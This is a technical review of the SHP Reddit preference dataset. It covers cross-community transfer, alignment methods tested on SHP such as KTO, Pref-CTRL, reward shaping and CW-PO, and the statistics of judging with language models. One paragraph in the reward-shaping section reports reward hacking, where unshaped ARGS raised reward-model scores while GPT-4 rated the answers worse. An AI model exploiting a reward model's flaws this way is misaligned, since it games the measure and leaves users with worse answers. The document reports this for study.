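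On present evidence, SHP's labels are about as predictable as HH-RLHF's helpfulness labels and perhaps more predictable than its harm labels. Some of this predictability may be a side effect of the timestamp rule, so it does not necessarily mean the labels are good.

GPT-4o's weak results in the PrefPalette tests are not unusual for a model without training on votes. When Wu and Choudhury simply asked Gemma-2b to choose between comments, it was right 55% or 56% of the time in each of their three communities. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, including forums on games, science and politics. Prompted language models reached an AUC of at most 0.62, while smaller text models trained on the communities' own data reached 0.74. A model trained in one community might therefore be of little use in another.

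### Transfer between communities

Stanford gives no figures for its warning that a model trained on askculinary will do badly on askcarguys. The askcarguys test file is also so small that a considerable drop in accuracy could go undetected. Because a model trained only on askculinary uses no askcarguys data in training, a researcher could test it on all 3,503 askcarguys pairs and reduce the margin of error from about 8 points to about 1.5.

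Few published experiments seem to train on one SHP community's votes and test on another's. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) learns a reward from askvet comments and tests it on askphilosophy comments, but its preferences are simulated rather than taken from votes. The true reward, which is the same in both forums, is a weighted sum of measurements such as sentiment, readability and relevance to the post. The experiment can therefore test how efficiently a method learns that reward, but not whether the two communities vote alike.

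In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran the nearest test with real votes, though on models that write answers rather than models that predict votes. They trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on askengineers and had them answer questions from askengineers and askculinary. A language model, GPT-5-nano, then compared each answer with the comment that Reddit's voters had preferred. The table gives the share of comparisons that the model's answer won, before training and after SFT and DPO.

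| Model | Stage | askengineers | askculinary |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | before | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| | after | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | before | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| | after | 60.0% | 56.7% |

After training on engineering questions, Llama's win rate rose by more than 9 points on engineering questions but by less than 1 on cooking questions, so almost none of the improvement carried over. Its win rates in the two forums ended only 2 points apart because it was already better at cooking questions before training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from small gaps like this that the change of forum leaves helpfulness largely unaffected. OLMo improved in neither forum, so it had no gain to transfer. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model and one direction of transfer, but it fits Stanford's warning better than it fits the claim that the forum hardly matters.

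Karouzos and colleagues suspected that their judge was overlooking problems of style. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the Llama model trained on engineering wrote mostly about fat, smoke and the danger of fire, and the judge did not penalise this. They therefore added a second judge, instructed to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum. Under this judge, the Llama models trained only on engineering lost 3 to 4 points on cooking questions. But a Llama model trained to imitate askculinary's own answers also lost 3.5 points, so much of the drop may come from the stricter judge rather than from the engineering training.

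A fall in accuracy between communities could have two quite different causes. The voters may want different things, or the model may simply be unfamiliar with the new kind of text. A short calculation shows how much the first could matter. Suppose a model predicts 72% of askculinary's votes, and the cooks and the car owners would choose the same answer in 80% of pairs. If the model understood cars as well as cooking, its accuracy on the car owners' votes would be

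```
0.72 · 0.80 + 0.28 · 0.20 ≈ 0.63
```

Disagreement on one pair in five would thus remove about 40% of the model's advantage over guessing.

Unfamiliar text can have a cost even when the votes are the same. Wu and Choudhury had a language model rewrite the comments of three subreddits in formal English, trained reward models on the rewritten versions, and tested them on comments as Reddit users had written them. The labels came from the same communities, but accuracy was 4 to 7 points lower than for models trained on the original comments:

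| Training data | legaladvice | askscience | explainlikeimfive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| rewritten comments | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| rewritten comments, with Wu and Choudhury's correction | 76% | 65% | 70% |
| original comments | 77% | 67% | 74% |

Their correction, called DIAL, uses labelled pairs from the source and unlabelled text from the target. One part of the model learns to predict preferences, and another learns to tell source text from target text. Training adjusts the model's internal representation until the two are hard to tell apart, so the model has to predict preferences from features they share. This recovered at least half of the loss in two of the three communities. Applying DIAL to askculinary and askcarguys could help separate the two causes of the drop, because training on unlabelled car text should repair the part that comes from unfamiliar text but could not teach the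 model that mechanics have different preferences.

Reward models also transfer unevenly between datasets outside SHP. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on three datasets meant to measure helpfulness (the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, and the newer HelpSteer3). A small model learned from human labels, and a larger model learned from the small model's predictions. The larger model often beat the smaller one on new pairs from the same dataset but did so less reliably on the other datasets. The paper's own method limits how far training can move the larger model's internal representations from their starting point. Even with this method, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 beat the smaller model by 4.7 points on UltraFeedback but fell 2.6 points short of it on HH-RLHF. Datasets meant to measure helpfulness may therefore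 still label it differently.

*WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models trained on very large amounts of forum data, is more encouraging. It trained models on votes from StackExchange, Reddit or Quora, or on the annotated dataset HelpSteer2, and tested each on the other sources. StackExchange's votes transferred particularly well. A model trained only on its mathematics site did about as well on benchmarks of general human preference as one trained on all of StackExchange. Mathematics differs from everyday chat about as much as cooking differs from cars, so a difference in subject does not by itself make a preference model fail. StackExchange's voters may reward qualities that people value almost everywhere, such as correctness and completeness.

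Telling a model which community voted can improve its predictions somewhat. In *ComPO* (2024), Kumar and colleagues trained reward models on their own Reddit data with and without the subreddit's name in the input. Including the name improved accuracy in most subreddits, even in datasets where the average gain was minimal. A small average gain would be expected if the question already reveals most communities. The result does not show how well a model would predict votes in a community whose votes were not in its training data.

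## Alignment methods tested on the pooled dataset

Most researchers who use SHP want to improve a language model's answers, not to predict votes. They usually test a new alignment method on HH-RLHF and then on SHP, with all 18 communities pooled.

### How a pooled test works

Researchers draw prompts at random from SHP's test split, often 1,000 of them, and have the model answer each one. They may then score the answers with a reward model and report the average. Or they may have a language model compare each answer with SHP's preferred comment or a rival method's answer to the same question, and report the win rate.

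Reddit's votes can have a large influence on the result if the method trains on SHP's preference pairs, or if the judge compares the model's answers with the preferred comments. Some researchers take only the questions from SHP and use a separate reward model for everything else. The votes then have no influence, so noise in them can't explain a small gain.

### KTO and noisy preferences

Kawin Ethayarajh, one of SHP's creators, also led an early alignment study that used it. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) first compared four existing methods, including DPO, on models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They trained the models on a mixture of three preference datasets, SHP, HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with the example answers that SFT would have imitated. Up to 7 billion parameters, alignment added virtually nothing to SFT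 alone. Because the datasets were mixed, these results don't show whether SHP was harder than the other two.

Their own method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It needs only a verdict on each answer, desirable or undesirable, so a preference pair becomes two separate examples. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the loss in a compact form:

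```
s     = log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]
value = λ · sigmoid( β · (s − z) )    if y is desirable
        λ · sigmoid( β · (z − s) )    if y is undesirable
loss  = average of (λ − value)
```

Here s measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and the reference point z is the model's average drift from its starting version. The weight λ can differ between desirable and undesirable answers, and β controls how quickly the value levels off.

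Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this loss suits noisy preferences. The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so examples that the model fits very badly have little effect on KTO training. The slope is 0.25 when β · (s − z) is 0 but only 0.018 when it is −4. In DPO, the corresponding weight rises from 0.5 to 0.98 as a pair's scaled reward margin falls from 0 to −4. KTO's small updates on badly fitted examples help if the labels are wrong but cause underfitting if the labels are right.

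They also consider contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of the labels for a question favour answer A over B and 40% favour B over A. The best possible DPO model then satisfies

```
π(A) / π(B) = [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] · (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)
```

With β at 0.5, the labels multiply the ratio of A to B by 2.25. If the starting model wrote B five times as often as A, the trained model still writes B more than twice as often, although most people prefer A. KTO with equal weights trains on A as a desirable example more often than as an undesirable one, so its loss keeps falling as A becomes more likely, and the model that minimizes the loss always writes A. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that KTO has the advantage when preferences are noisy or intransitive (they form cycles), and that DPO has it when preferences are cleaner.

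The argument about contradictions does not apply directly to SHP, because the labels within a post cannot contradict each other or form a cycle. The argument about badly fitting examples still applies, because a chance vote can mislabel a pair.

Splitting SHP's pairs into single examples can introduce contradictory labels. In the askacademia thread about overlong presentations, the reply with 6 points beats two earlier replies and loses to two later ones. DPO can learn from those four pairs that the reply ranks between the others. KTO would get the reply as four separate examples, two labeled desirable and two undesirable. If the labels have equal weight, these examples cancel out because sigmoid(v) + sigmoid(−v) is always 1, and the model learns nothing about that reply.

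### Pref-CTRL

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, leave the language model's weights alone and change its internal state while it writes. They build on an earlier method, RE-Control. At each token, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. A small separate network, the value function V, learns to predict from this state how a reward model will score the finished answer. The method then moves the hidden state h in the direction that raises the prediction, 100 times per token:

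```
h ← h + a · (gradient of V at h)
```

The step size a is 0.5 for HH-RLHF and 1 for SHP, a difference that Ashrafi and colleagues attribute to SHP's "greater complexity".

RE-Control trains V on the model's own answers and the reward model's scores, so it doesn't use the votes. Pref-CTRL adds two terms that do:

```
margin term      = −log sigmoid( V(preferred) − V(rejected) )
regularizer term = ( V(generated) − V(preferred) )²
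```

The margin term is the usual reward-model loss, applied to hidden states. The regularizer keeps the value of the model's own answer close to that of the preferred comment, to make the model less likely to produce lower-quality answers with high predicted scores.

Three language models judged answers to 1,000 random test prompts from each dataset, comparing each answer with the dataset's preferred one. The table gives the win rates, with an ordinary DPO model for reference.

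| Base model | Dataset | Method | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna-7B | SHP | RE-Control | 66.8% | 66.7% | 53.5% |
| | | Pref-CTRL | 73.5% | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| | | DPO | 71.8% | 70.7% | 56.3% |
| | HH-RLHF | RE-Control | 81.9% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| | | Pref-CTRL | 82.9% | 85.6% | 74.6% |
| | | DPO | 85.1% | 89.0% | 81.2% |
| Hermes3-8B | SHP | RE-Control | 79.8% | 74.8% | 60.9% |
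| | | Pref-CTRL | 80.4% | 76.4% | 61.4% |
| | | DPO | 83.5% | 79.1% | 65.8% |
| | HH-RLHF | RE-Control | 85.5% | 84.0% | 73.1% |
| | | Pref-CTRL | 85.7% | 84.3% | 73.6% |
| | | DPO | 86.8% | 78.7% | 75.8% |

The choice of judge affects the results more than the choice of method. As judges, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.1 differ by 20 points on the same Vicuna answers to SHP's questions. Judges are instructed to consider depth and level of detail, which puts a two-line Reddit comment at a disadvantage even if many people upvoted it. A high win rate on SHP therefore doesn't mean that Reddit's voters would have preferred the model's answers.

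Ashrafi and colleagues mark the rise from 53.5% to 53.7% as statistically significant, which is hard to believe because it amounts to two more wins in 1,000 prompts. Even if the two methods had the same result on the other 998, Pref-CTRL would win both of the remaining prompts by chance a quarter of the time. The test may have used the judges' numerical scores instead of wins.

The trained value functions were also tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, Pref-CTRL's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 83% of the time after training on SHP and 80% after training on HH-RLHF. With DeepSeek as the judge, the rates were 75% and 67%. Training on SHP gave better results with both judges, although its makers did not design it for reducing harm.

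### Reward shaping as a Stackelberg game

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, also steer a fixed model as it writes, but by changing the reward. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), so a modest reward may not be enough to overcome another answer's much higher starting probability. In their example, a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values these answers at 1 and 2. With β at 1, using those values as rewards raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%, which increases the average value to the user from 1.23 to 1.69.

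Wang and colleagues treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first by setting the reward and the language model, as the follower, makes its best response. The leader chooses rewards to maximize the average value of the model's answers to the user, but must keep every reward between 0 and a limit B, because extreme rewards can make a model produce incoherent text.

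The best strategy is all or nothing:

```
shaped reward = B   if r(x, y) > m(x)
                0   if r(x, y) < m(x)
```

Here r is the original reward, and the threshold m is the average original reward of the answers that the model gives after shaping. Raising the reward for one answer takes probability from all the others, which helps only if that answer's original reward is above m. In the political example, with B = 3, m is 1.69, so only the neutral answer gets the reward.

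To estimate m for a prompt, the researchers can sample ten answers from the unaligned model and solve

```
Σ wᵢ · (rᵢ − m) = 0
where wᵢ = exp(B/β) if rᵢ ≥ m, and 1 otherwise
```

The sum falls steadily as m rises, so a simple search finds the only solution. In practice, a smooth curve, B · sigmoid(α · (r − m)), replaces the sudden jump at m, and α sets the curve's steepness.

They added shaping to two existing methods. ARGS has a reward model score the ten likeliest next tokens at every step, and controlled decoding (CD) trains a network in advance to predict the eventual reward. These are the average rewards on 1,000 random test prompts from each dataset:

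| Model | Dataset | Unaligned | ARGS | Shaped ARGS | CD | Shaped CD |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| | SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| Llama3-8B | HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | – | – |
| | SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | – | – |

The Llama rows have no CD results because CD didn't improve that model even without shaping.

The same reward model guides the generation of a response and scores the result, so a higher score could come from exploiting the reward model's flaws. Wang and colleagues saw this happen on HH-RLHF. When they increased the reward strength, unshaped ARGS earned higher rewards, but GPT-4 rated its answers at least as good as the unaligned model's on fewer than 40% of prompts.

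They therefore had GPT-4 compare shaped and unshaped answers to 300 prompts. On SHP, shaped ARGS won or tied 75.3% of the time with Qwen and 66.7% with Llama, and shaped CD won or tied 64.0% of the time with Qwen. On HH-RLHF, the corresponding figures were 66.7%, 59.3% and 69.0%. Counting ties as successes inflates these rates. A method that tied on 35% of prompts and won half of the rest would score 67.5%.

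Wang and colleagues took questions from SHP, had their own models answer them, and scored the answers with public reward models called Skywork, so the experiment did not use Reddit's votes. For CD they used the first 10,000 prompts of the training split. Loading SHP's folders in alphabetical order puts askacademia's 31,450 training pairs first, so without shuffling, the first 10,000 rows would all come from that community.

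### Distributed DPO

*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) studies how to run DPO when preference data is held by separate users or institutions that can't share it. In the federated version, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own pairs, and a server averages the copies. In the decentralized version, participants average their copies with their neighbours' instead. SHP seems well suited to this, since each subreddit could act as a participant with its own preferences.

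The theory covers such differences. If every participant takes part in every round, Jiang proves that the average squared size of the loss's gradient, which is zero once training has settled, is at most

```
2·D / (η·E·R)  +  2·L·η·ζ² / N  +  8·L²·η²·E·κ²
```

D is how far the loss starts above its minimum, η is the learning rate, E is the number of local steps per round, R is the number of rounds, and N is the number of participants. L measures how abruptly the gradient can change, and ζ² measures the noise in the gradient. κ² measures how much the participants' gradients differ, so it would be larger if cooks and engineers had different preferences.

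The experiment didn't divide the data by subreddit, however. Jiang gave five participants 120 pairs each, with no overlap, and describes this as creating differences between them, but separate random samples from the same pool don't differ systematically. Even a split by subreddit might have had no visible effect, because the learning rate of 0.0001 multiplies the κ² term by a hundred-millionth.

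Jiang trained DistilGPT-2, which has only 82 million parameters, and reports gradients and training loss but no evaluation of the model's answers. In the full federated version, each participant trained for 80 rounds of three steps, with four pairs per step, and so went through its data about eight times. The falling loss could therefore partly reflect memorisation.

SHP's results depended more on the number of participants in each round than HH-RLHF's did, which Jiang attributes to SHP's "higher crowd-sourced preference noise". This difference doesn't measure label noise directly, because gradient noise also depends on the texts and the model. The remaining gradient was in fact smaller on SHP at every participation level (0.10, against about 0.67 on HH-RLHF, with all five participants).

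Jiang also describes SHP's preferred response as the one with more upvotes, and discards pairs with equal scores, which SHP doesn't contain. Ashrafi and colleagues call the "higher rated comment" preferred, and Wang and colleagues write that Reddit users annotated one response as more helpful. None of these descriptions mentions posting time, though Afzali and colleagues state the timestamp rule. Leaving out the rule doesn't change the labels in the downloaded files, but readers won't know that SHP excludes an answer that was both first in its thread and the most popular.

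### Whether gains are smaller on SHP

Gains on the two datasets can be compared fairly only if the same reward model scores both, because reward models can rank answers very differently. Wang and colleagues had three reward models rank ten answers to each of 300 HH-RLHF prompts. UltraRM, which Ashrafi and colleagues used, and Skywork's Qwen model ordered 40% of answer pairs differently and ranked the same answer first for only 20% of prompts.

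Each row below uses one judge for both datasets. The first six rows give differences in average Skywork reward, and the rest give percentage-point differences in win rate.

| Comparison | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---:|---:|
| ARGS over unaligned Qwen | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| CD over unaligned Qwen | +0.33 | +0.15 |
| ARGS over unaligned Llama | +2.11 | +1.35 |
| Shaping added to ARGS, Qwen | +0.10 | +0.14 |
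| Shaping added to CD, Qwen | +0.14 | +0.27 |
| Shaping added to ARGS, Llama | +0.17 | +0.32 |
| Pref-CTRL over RE-Control, Vicuna (Llama 3.3) | +1.0 | +6.7 |
| The same (DeepSeek) | +0.2 | +3.3 |
| The same (GPT-5.1) | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Pref-CTRL over RE-Control, Hermes (Llama 3.3) | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| The same (DeepSeek) | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| The same (GPT-5.1) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Gains over an unaligned model are smaller on SHP than on HH-RLHF in all three comparisons. The unaligned models start with higher rewards on SHP's questions, so they may have less room to improve. With shaping, both models reach higher average rewards on SHP than on HH-RLHF. These tests didn't use the votes, so the smaller gains don't show whether the labels are noisy.

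New methods usually show larger gains over older ones on SHP than on the other dataset. This is true in all three shaping comparisons and in four of the six Pref-CTRL comparisons, with one of the six tied. The differences are mostly small, and the Pref-CTRL experiments used different step sizes on the two datasets, so I would not conclude that gains are easier to achieve on SHP.

Pref-CTRL's absolute win rates are lower on SHP than on HH-RLHF for both base models and with all three judges. However, the judges compare its responses with upvoted human comments on SHP, and with replies from a chatbot of 2022 or earlier on HH-RLHF.

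### What a pooled average hides

A random sample of 1,000 pairs from SHP's test split would contain roughly these numbers from each community:

| Community | Expected pairs |
|---|---:|
| askengineers | 143 |
| askculinary | 139 |
| asksciencefiction | 108 |
| changemyview | 100 |
| askacademia | 93 |
| askbaking | 84 |
| the other twelve together | 333 |

Askhistorians and askcarguys contribute the fewest pairs, about nine and six respectively. A method could fail on every askcarguys pair and lose only about half a point overall.

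Suppose a new method raises the win rate by 5 points in each of the six communities named in the table and lowers it by 5 points in each of the other twelve. The pooled result is a gain:

```
0.667 · 5 − 0.333 · 5 ≈ +1.7 points
```

If the researchers weighted the 18 communities equally, the same answers would show a loss of 1.7 points. Both averages are valid, but the pooled one measures performance on SHP's particular mix of subreddits, which depends on how many usable pairs each one supplied.

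Drawing equal numbers from each community would not solve the problem at this sample size. With about 55 prompts per community, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is ±13 points, far more than most of the gains above. A sample of pairs can also repeat questions, which makes the real uncertainty larger. Measuring results by community requires several hundred different questions from each, which is practical only for the larger communities. Afzali and colleagues did this, testing separately on askacademia, askbaking, askengineers and askphilosophy.

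## Four communities as a test of training with weak annotators

Human preference labels are expensive, so Afzali and colleagues tested whether a very small language model could learn from some of the labels and then supply the rest. Their paper, published in 2026 at the machine learning conference ICLR, uses HH-RLHF, TL;DR and UltraFeedback for its main experiments. After a reviewer's comment, they added four SHP communities in an appendix: askacademia, askbaking, askengineers and askphilosophy. A later study of training costs used the same four. The appendix is the source of the phrase "a more complex preference dataset", and it contains one of the few experiments that align models on SHP's communities one at a time.

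### Confidence-weighted preference optimization

The method, confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO), starts by splitting the training pairs at random. A "weak" model of half a billion parameters or fewer gets 30% of the pairs, with their human labels. It trains as a reward model, with a scoring layer on top. It then scores both answers in each of the other pairs, and the higher-scoring answer becomes the preferred one. A larger "strong" model learns from these machine-made labels, with a weight on each pair's loss:

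```
weight = 2 · ( sigmoid( s(preferred) − s(rejected) ) − 0.5 )
```

Here, s is the weak model's score. Suppose it scores two replies about dense bread at 1.8 and 0.7. The gap is 1.1 and sigmoid(1.1) is 0.75, so the weight is 2 · (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.5. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. Every pair stays in the training data, but pairs with nearly equal scores have almost no influence.

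If the weak model's probabilities are right, three out of four labels like this one are correct. At the start of DPO, a wrong label pushes the strong model exactly as hard as a correct one, but in the opposite direction, so the wrong label cancels one of the three correct ones. That leaves the net push of two pairs out of four, which is why the number is 0.5. This equivalence doesn't hold later in training. A model trained on three correct labels and one wrong one would settle at a 75% preference, while the weighted loss keeps pushing in the same direction, only more gently.

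All this depends on whether the weak model's confidence is justified. Afzali and colleagues call the weight "well-calibrated", but the formula only guarantees a number between 0 and 1. In one discouraging example they give from HH-RLHF, someone asks how to get away with not paying taxes and both replies are about downloading something, yet the weak model's preference contradicts the human label with a weight of 0.9999.

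The weighting came from an experiment with filtering. When Afzali and colleagues kept only the 30% of pairs on which the weak model was most confident, a 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 70.0% gold reward accuracy (GRA) on HH-RLHF, compared with 65.7% when it trained on human labels. The best cutoff varied between datasets, so they weighted the pairs instead of filtering them. They trained the annotator on 30% of the labels because using more improved it little. Their smallest annotator agreed with 60.4% of human choices after training on 10% of the data, 64.8% after 30%, and 64.9% after 50%.

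### Results on the other datasets

The table gives the average GRA over HH-RLHF, TL;DR and UltraFeedback. All three columns use the same 70% of the pairs and differ in who labelled them. The unweighted column shows results for an earlier method by Tao and Li (2025), in which a weak model also labels the pairs but every pair counts equally. OPT is an older model family from Meta. IPO replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed share of wrong labels, here 10%.

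| Strong model | Loss | Human labels | Weak labels, unweighted | Weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT-13B | DPO | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| | IPO | 58.3% | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| | rDPO | 56.3% | 55.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| | IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| | rDPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

Weighted labels score highest in every row, averaging 69.1% across the rows, compared with 65.8% for human labels and 65.7% for unweighted ones. Afzali and colleagues describe these gains as about 5%, which is the relative increase; the absolute gains are a little over 3 percentage points. With GPT-4 as the judge, weighted labels also had the highest average in all six rows.

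Whether the weights caused the improvement is less clear, because the weighted and unweighted columns also differ in the quality of the annotator. Tao and Li's weak model has no scoring layer. It learns to write answers and then judges a pair by the probability it assigns to each one. On HH-RLHF, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way agreed with 52.6% of the human labels, while the version with a scoring layer agreed with 63.2%.

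At 52.6%, these labels are hardly better than coin flips, yet the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them with DPO reached a GRA of 81.4% on HH-RLHF, against 78.8% with the human labels. If nearly random labels can bring as much improvement as human ones, GRA can't be a good measure of how informative the labels are. Some of the improvement may come from fixing obvious failures of the SFT model, which almost any further training might do. Asked how to keep a baby's teeth clean, one SFT model replied that it didn't have the specific information. Another, asked to summarise a post, wrote only "You are an assistant specialized in summarizing user-generated content."

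The columns probably have different starting points too. Before preference training, the strong model learns to imitate the answers that the column's annotator preferred. A model with poor labels may therefore start with worse answers, which are easier to beat. Suppose two models both finish with a reward of 0.2, and the chance of winning is the sigmoid of the reward gap. If one started at 0 and the other at −0.2, their GRAs would be 55% and 60%. Comparing the finished models directly avoids this problem. Afzali and colleagues did so for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, and the model with weighted labels had the higher reward on more than half the prompts. They did not report a direct comparison on SHP.

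### Results on the four communities

For each community, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was trained on 30% of the training pairs and then labelled the rest to train Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In askphilosophy, the smallest of the four, the small model learned from about 3,100 pairs and labelled about 7,200. In askengineers, it learned from about 17,100 and labelled about 40,000. These counts include any pairs dropped for length. The judge was SteamSHP-Large.

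| Community | Strong model | Human labels | Weak labels, unweighted | Weak labels, weighted |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| askacademia | 7B | 53.6% | 55.1% | 56.4% |
| | 14B | 50.6% | 53.3% | 55.1% |
| askbaking | 7B | 49.1% | 50.9% | 51.4% |
| | 14B | 56.6% | about 54.6% | 58.4% |
| askengineers | 7B | 56.9% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| | 14B | 54.9% | 57.2% | 55.4% |
| askphilosophy | 7B | 58.1% | 59.1% | 60.0% |
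| | 14B | 51.0% | 58.2% | 56.8% |
| Average | | 53.9% | 55.8% | 56.6% |

(The approximate figure for askbaking follows from the column's average.)

Training on the voters' own preferences achieved little. In three of the eight rows, the result was within about a point of 50%, the level that would mean DPO made no difference. Training on weighted weak labels did better than training on human labels in every row, by 2.7 points on average.

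Their advantage over unweighted labels is much smaller. The paper reports a 1.4% gain, which is again relative (56.6 divided by 55.8 is 1.014). The absolute gain is 0.8 points. The weighted method did worse than the unweighted one in two rows, askengineers and askphilosophy with the 14-billion-parameter model. More than half of the average gain comes from one row, askbaking with the same model.

SHP uses the same comment in several pairs, which may have helped the weak annotators. Afzali and colleagues describe their 30/70 split as random, and if they split pairs instead of posts, the same comments appear on both sides. In the askacademia thread about overlong student presentations, for example, the last reply wins all six of its pairs. The chance that at least one of those pairs is in the annotator's 30% is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. An annotator that has memorized the reply as a winner can then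 label the remaining pairs correctly without comparing the comments. HH-RLHF has far less of this repetition.

Repetition may also have hurt the strong models. They were trained to imitate the preferred answers for three passes through the data, then trained with DPO for five more. A comment that wins six pairs could appear as a winner 30 times during DPO alone, which makes it easy to memorise.

### How much could be luck

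If a judge compares answers to n independent prompts and the aligned model wins a share p of them, the standard error of p is

```
√( p · (1 − p) / n )
```

Stanford's test file for askphilosophy has 677 pairs, which gives a standard error of 1.9 points. The true figure should fall within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time, so a GRA of 56% is barely distinguishable from 52%. The standard errors for the other three communities are 1.0 to 1.3 points.

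Those figures are too optimistic because the pairs are not independent. SHP has at most 7,500 posts per subreddit and puts 5% of them in the test file, so no community can have more than 375 different test posts.

| Community | Test pairs | Pairs per question, at least | Standard error if pairs are independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| askacademia | 1,708 | 4.6 | 1.2 points |
| askbaking | 1,544 | 4.1 | 1.3 points |
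| askengineers | 2,638 | 7.0 | 1.0 points |
| askphilosophy | 677 | 1.8 | 1.9 points |

A test that goes through the file pair by pair gives the models the same questions repeatedly. The models in these experiments write with some randomness, so each repeat produces a slightly different answer and adds a little information. If repeats added none, the standard error would be at least 2.6 points in all four communities, and askengineers would have no advantage from its much larger file.

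None of this accounts for chance variation in training. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once because of the cost. A different random seed could produce a different model from the same data, and two features of their results suggest that the effect may be large. With human labels, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raises the GRA by 7.5 points in askbaking but lowers it by 7.1 in askphilosophy, with no obvious reason for the difference. On HH-RLHF, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on human labels scores 71.1% in one of the paper's tables and 61.8% in another, although the models and data appear to be the same.

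For the main datasets, the researchers split the test prompts into three parts and reported how much the results varied between them. The standard deviation was usually between 1 and 5 points. This measures only variation due to the choice of prompts, since they tested the same trained model on all three parts.

Pooling the communities reduces the noise. If we average the two model sizes within each community and treat each community as one observation, weighted weak labels beat human labels by 2.7 points, with a standard error of 0.6. Four observations are few, but weighted weak labels did better in all four, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Their advantage over unweighted labels is 0.8 points, also with a standard error of 0.6, and could easily be due to chance.

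### What an unreliable judge does to the numbers

SteamSHP-Large predicts about 72% of SHP's labels correctly. A judge that makes many mistakes pulls every result towards 50%, and a short calculation shows by how much. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between a true rate and a measured one:

```
measured = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)
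```

For GRA, θ is the share of prompts on which the aligned model's answer really is better than the SFT model's. The judge recognises a better answer with probability q₁ and a worse one with probability q₀. If both are 0.72 and θ is 0.65, the measured rate is

```
0.65 · 0.72 + 0.35 · 0.28 = 0.566
```

A model that improved the answers to 65% of prompts would therefore score 56.6%, which is also the average for weighted labels. Improving every answer would yield only 72%, so with this judge, no training method could match on SHP the 78.8% that the larger Qwen model reached on HH-RLHF.

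Solving for θ turns a measured rate back into an estimate of the true one:

```
θ = (measured + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)
```

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The estimator gives averages of about 59% for human labels, 63% for unweighted labels and 65% for weighted labels. The gaps between the methods more than double, but the standard errors do too, so the evidence for any difference is no stronger than before.

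The judge's accuracy also varies by community, according to Stanford NLP's own tests, which can change how the communities rank. The measured rates below are averages over the two model sizes.

| Community | Judge's accuracy | Measured GRA, weighted labels | Estimated true rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| askacademia | 74.4% | 55.8% | 62% |
| askbaking | 66.6% | 54.9% | 65% |
| askengineers | 71.5% | 57.3% | 67% |
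| askphilosophy | 68.4% | 58.4% | 73% |

askbaking has the lowest measured GRA, which could suggest that bakers' preferences are the hardest to learn from. After the correction, askacademia is last. The estimates are very rough, since in askphilosophy a standard error of 1.9 points on a single result becomes about 5.

These corrections take human judgement as the truth and assume that people agree on it, and both assumptions are doubtful here. SteamSHP's 72% is its rate of agreement with Reddit's votes, some of which are wrong. If a tenth of the labels favour the worse answer, a judge that matches 72% of them picks the better answer about 78% of the time. A true rate of 65% would then show up as 58%.

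The calculation also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the models' answers as on Reddit comments. Two answers from versions of the same model are usually more alike than two people's comments, so the real accuracy may well be lower. In addition, SteamSHP works on inputs of up to 512 tokens, and Afzali and colleagues generally let their models write answers up to that length. A long answer would not have fitted into the judge's input along with the question, so the judge may have received only part of one of them.

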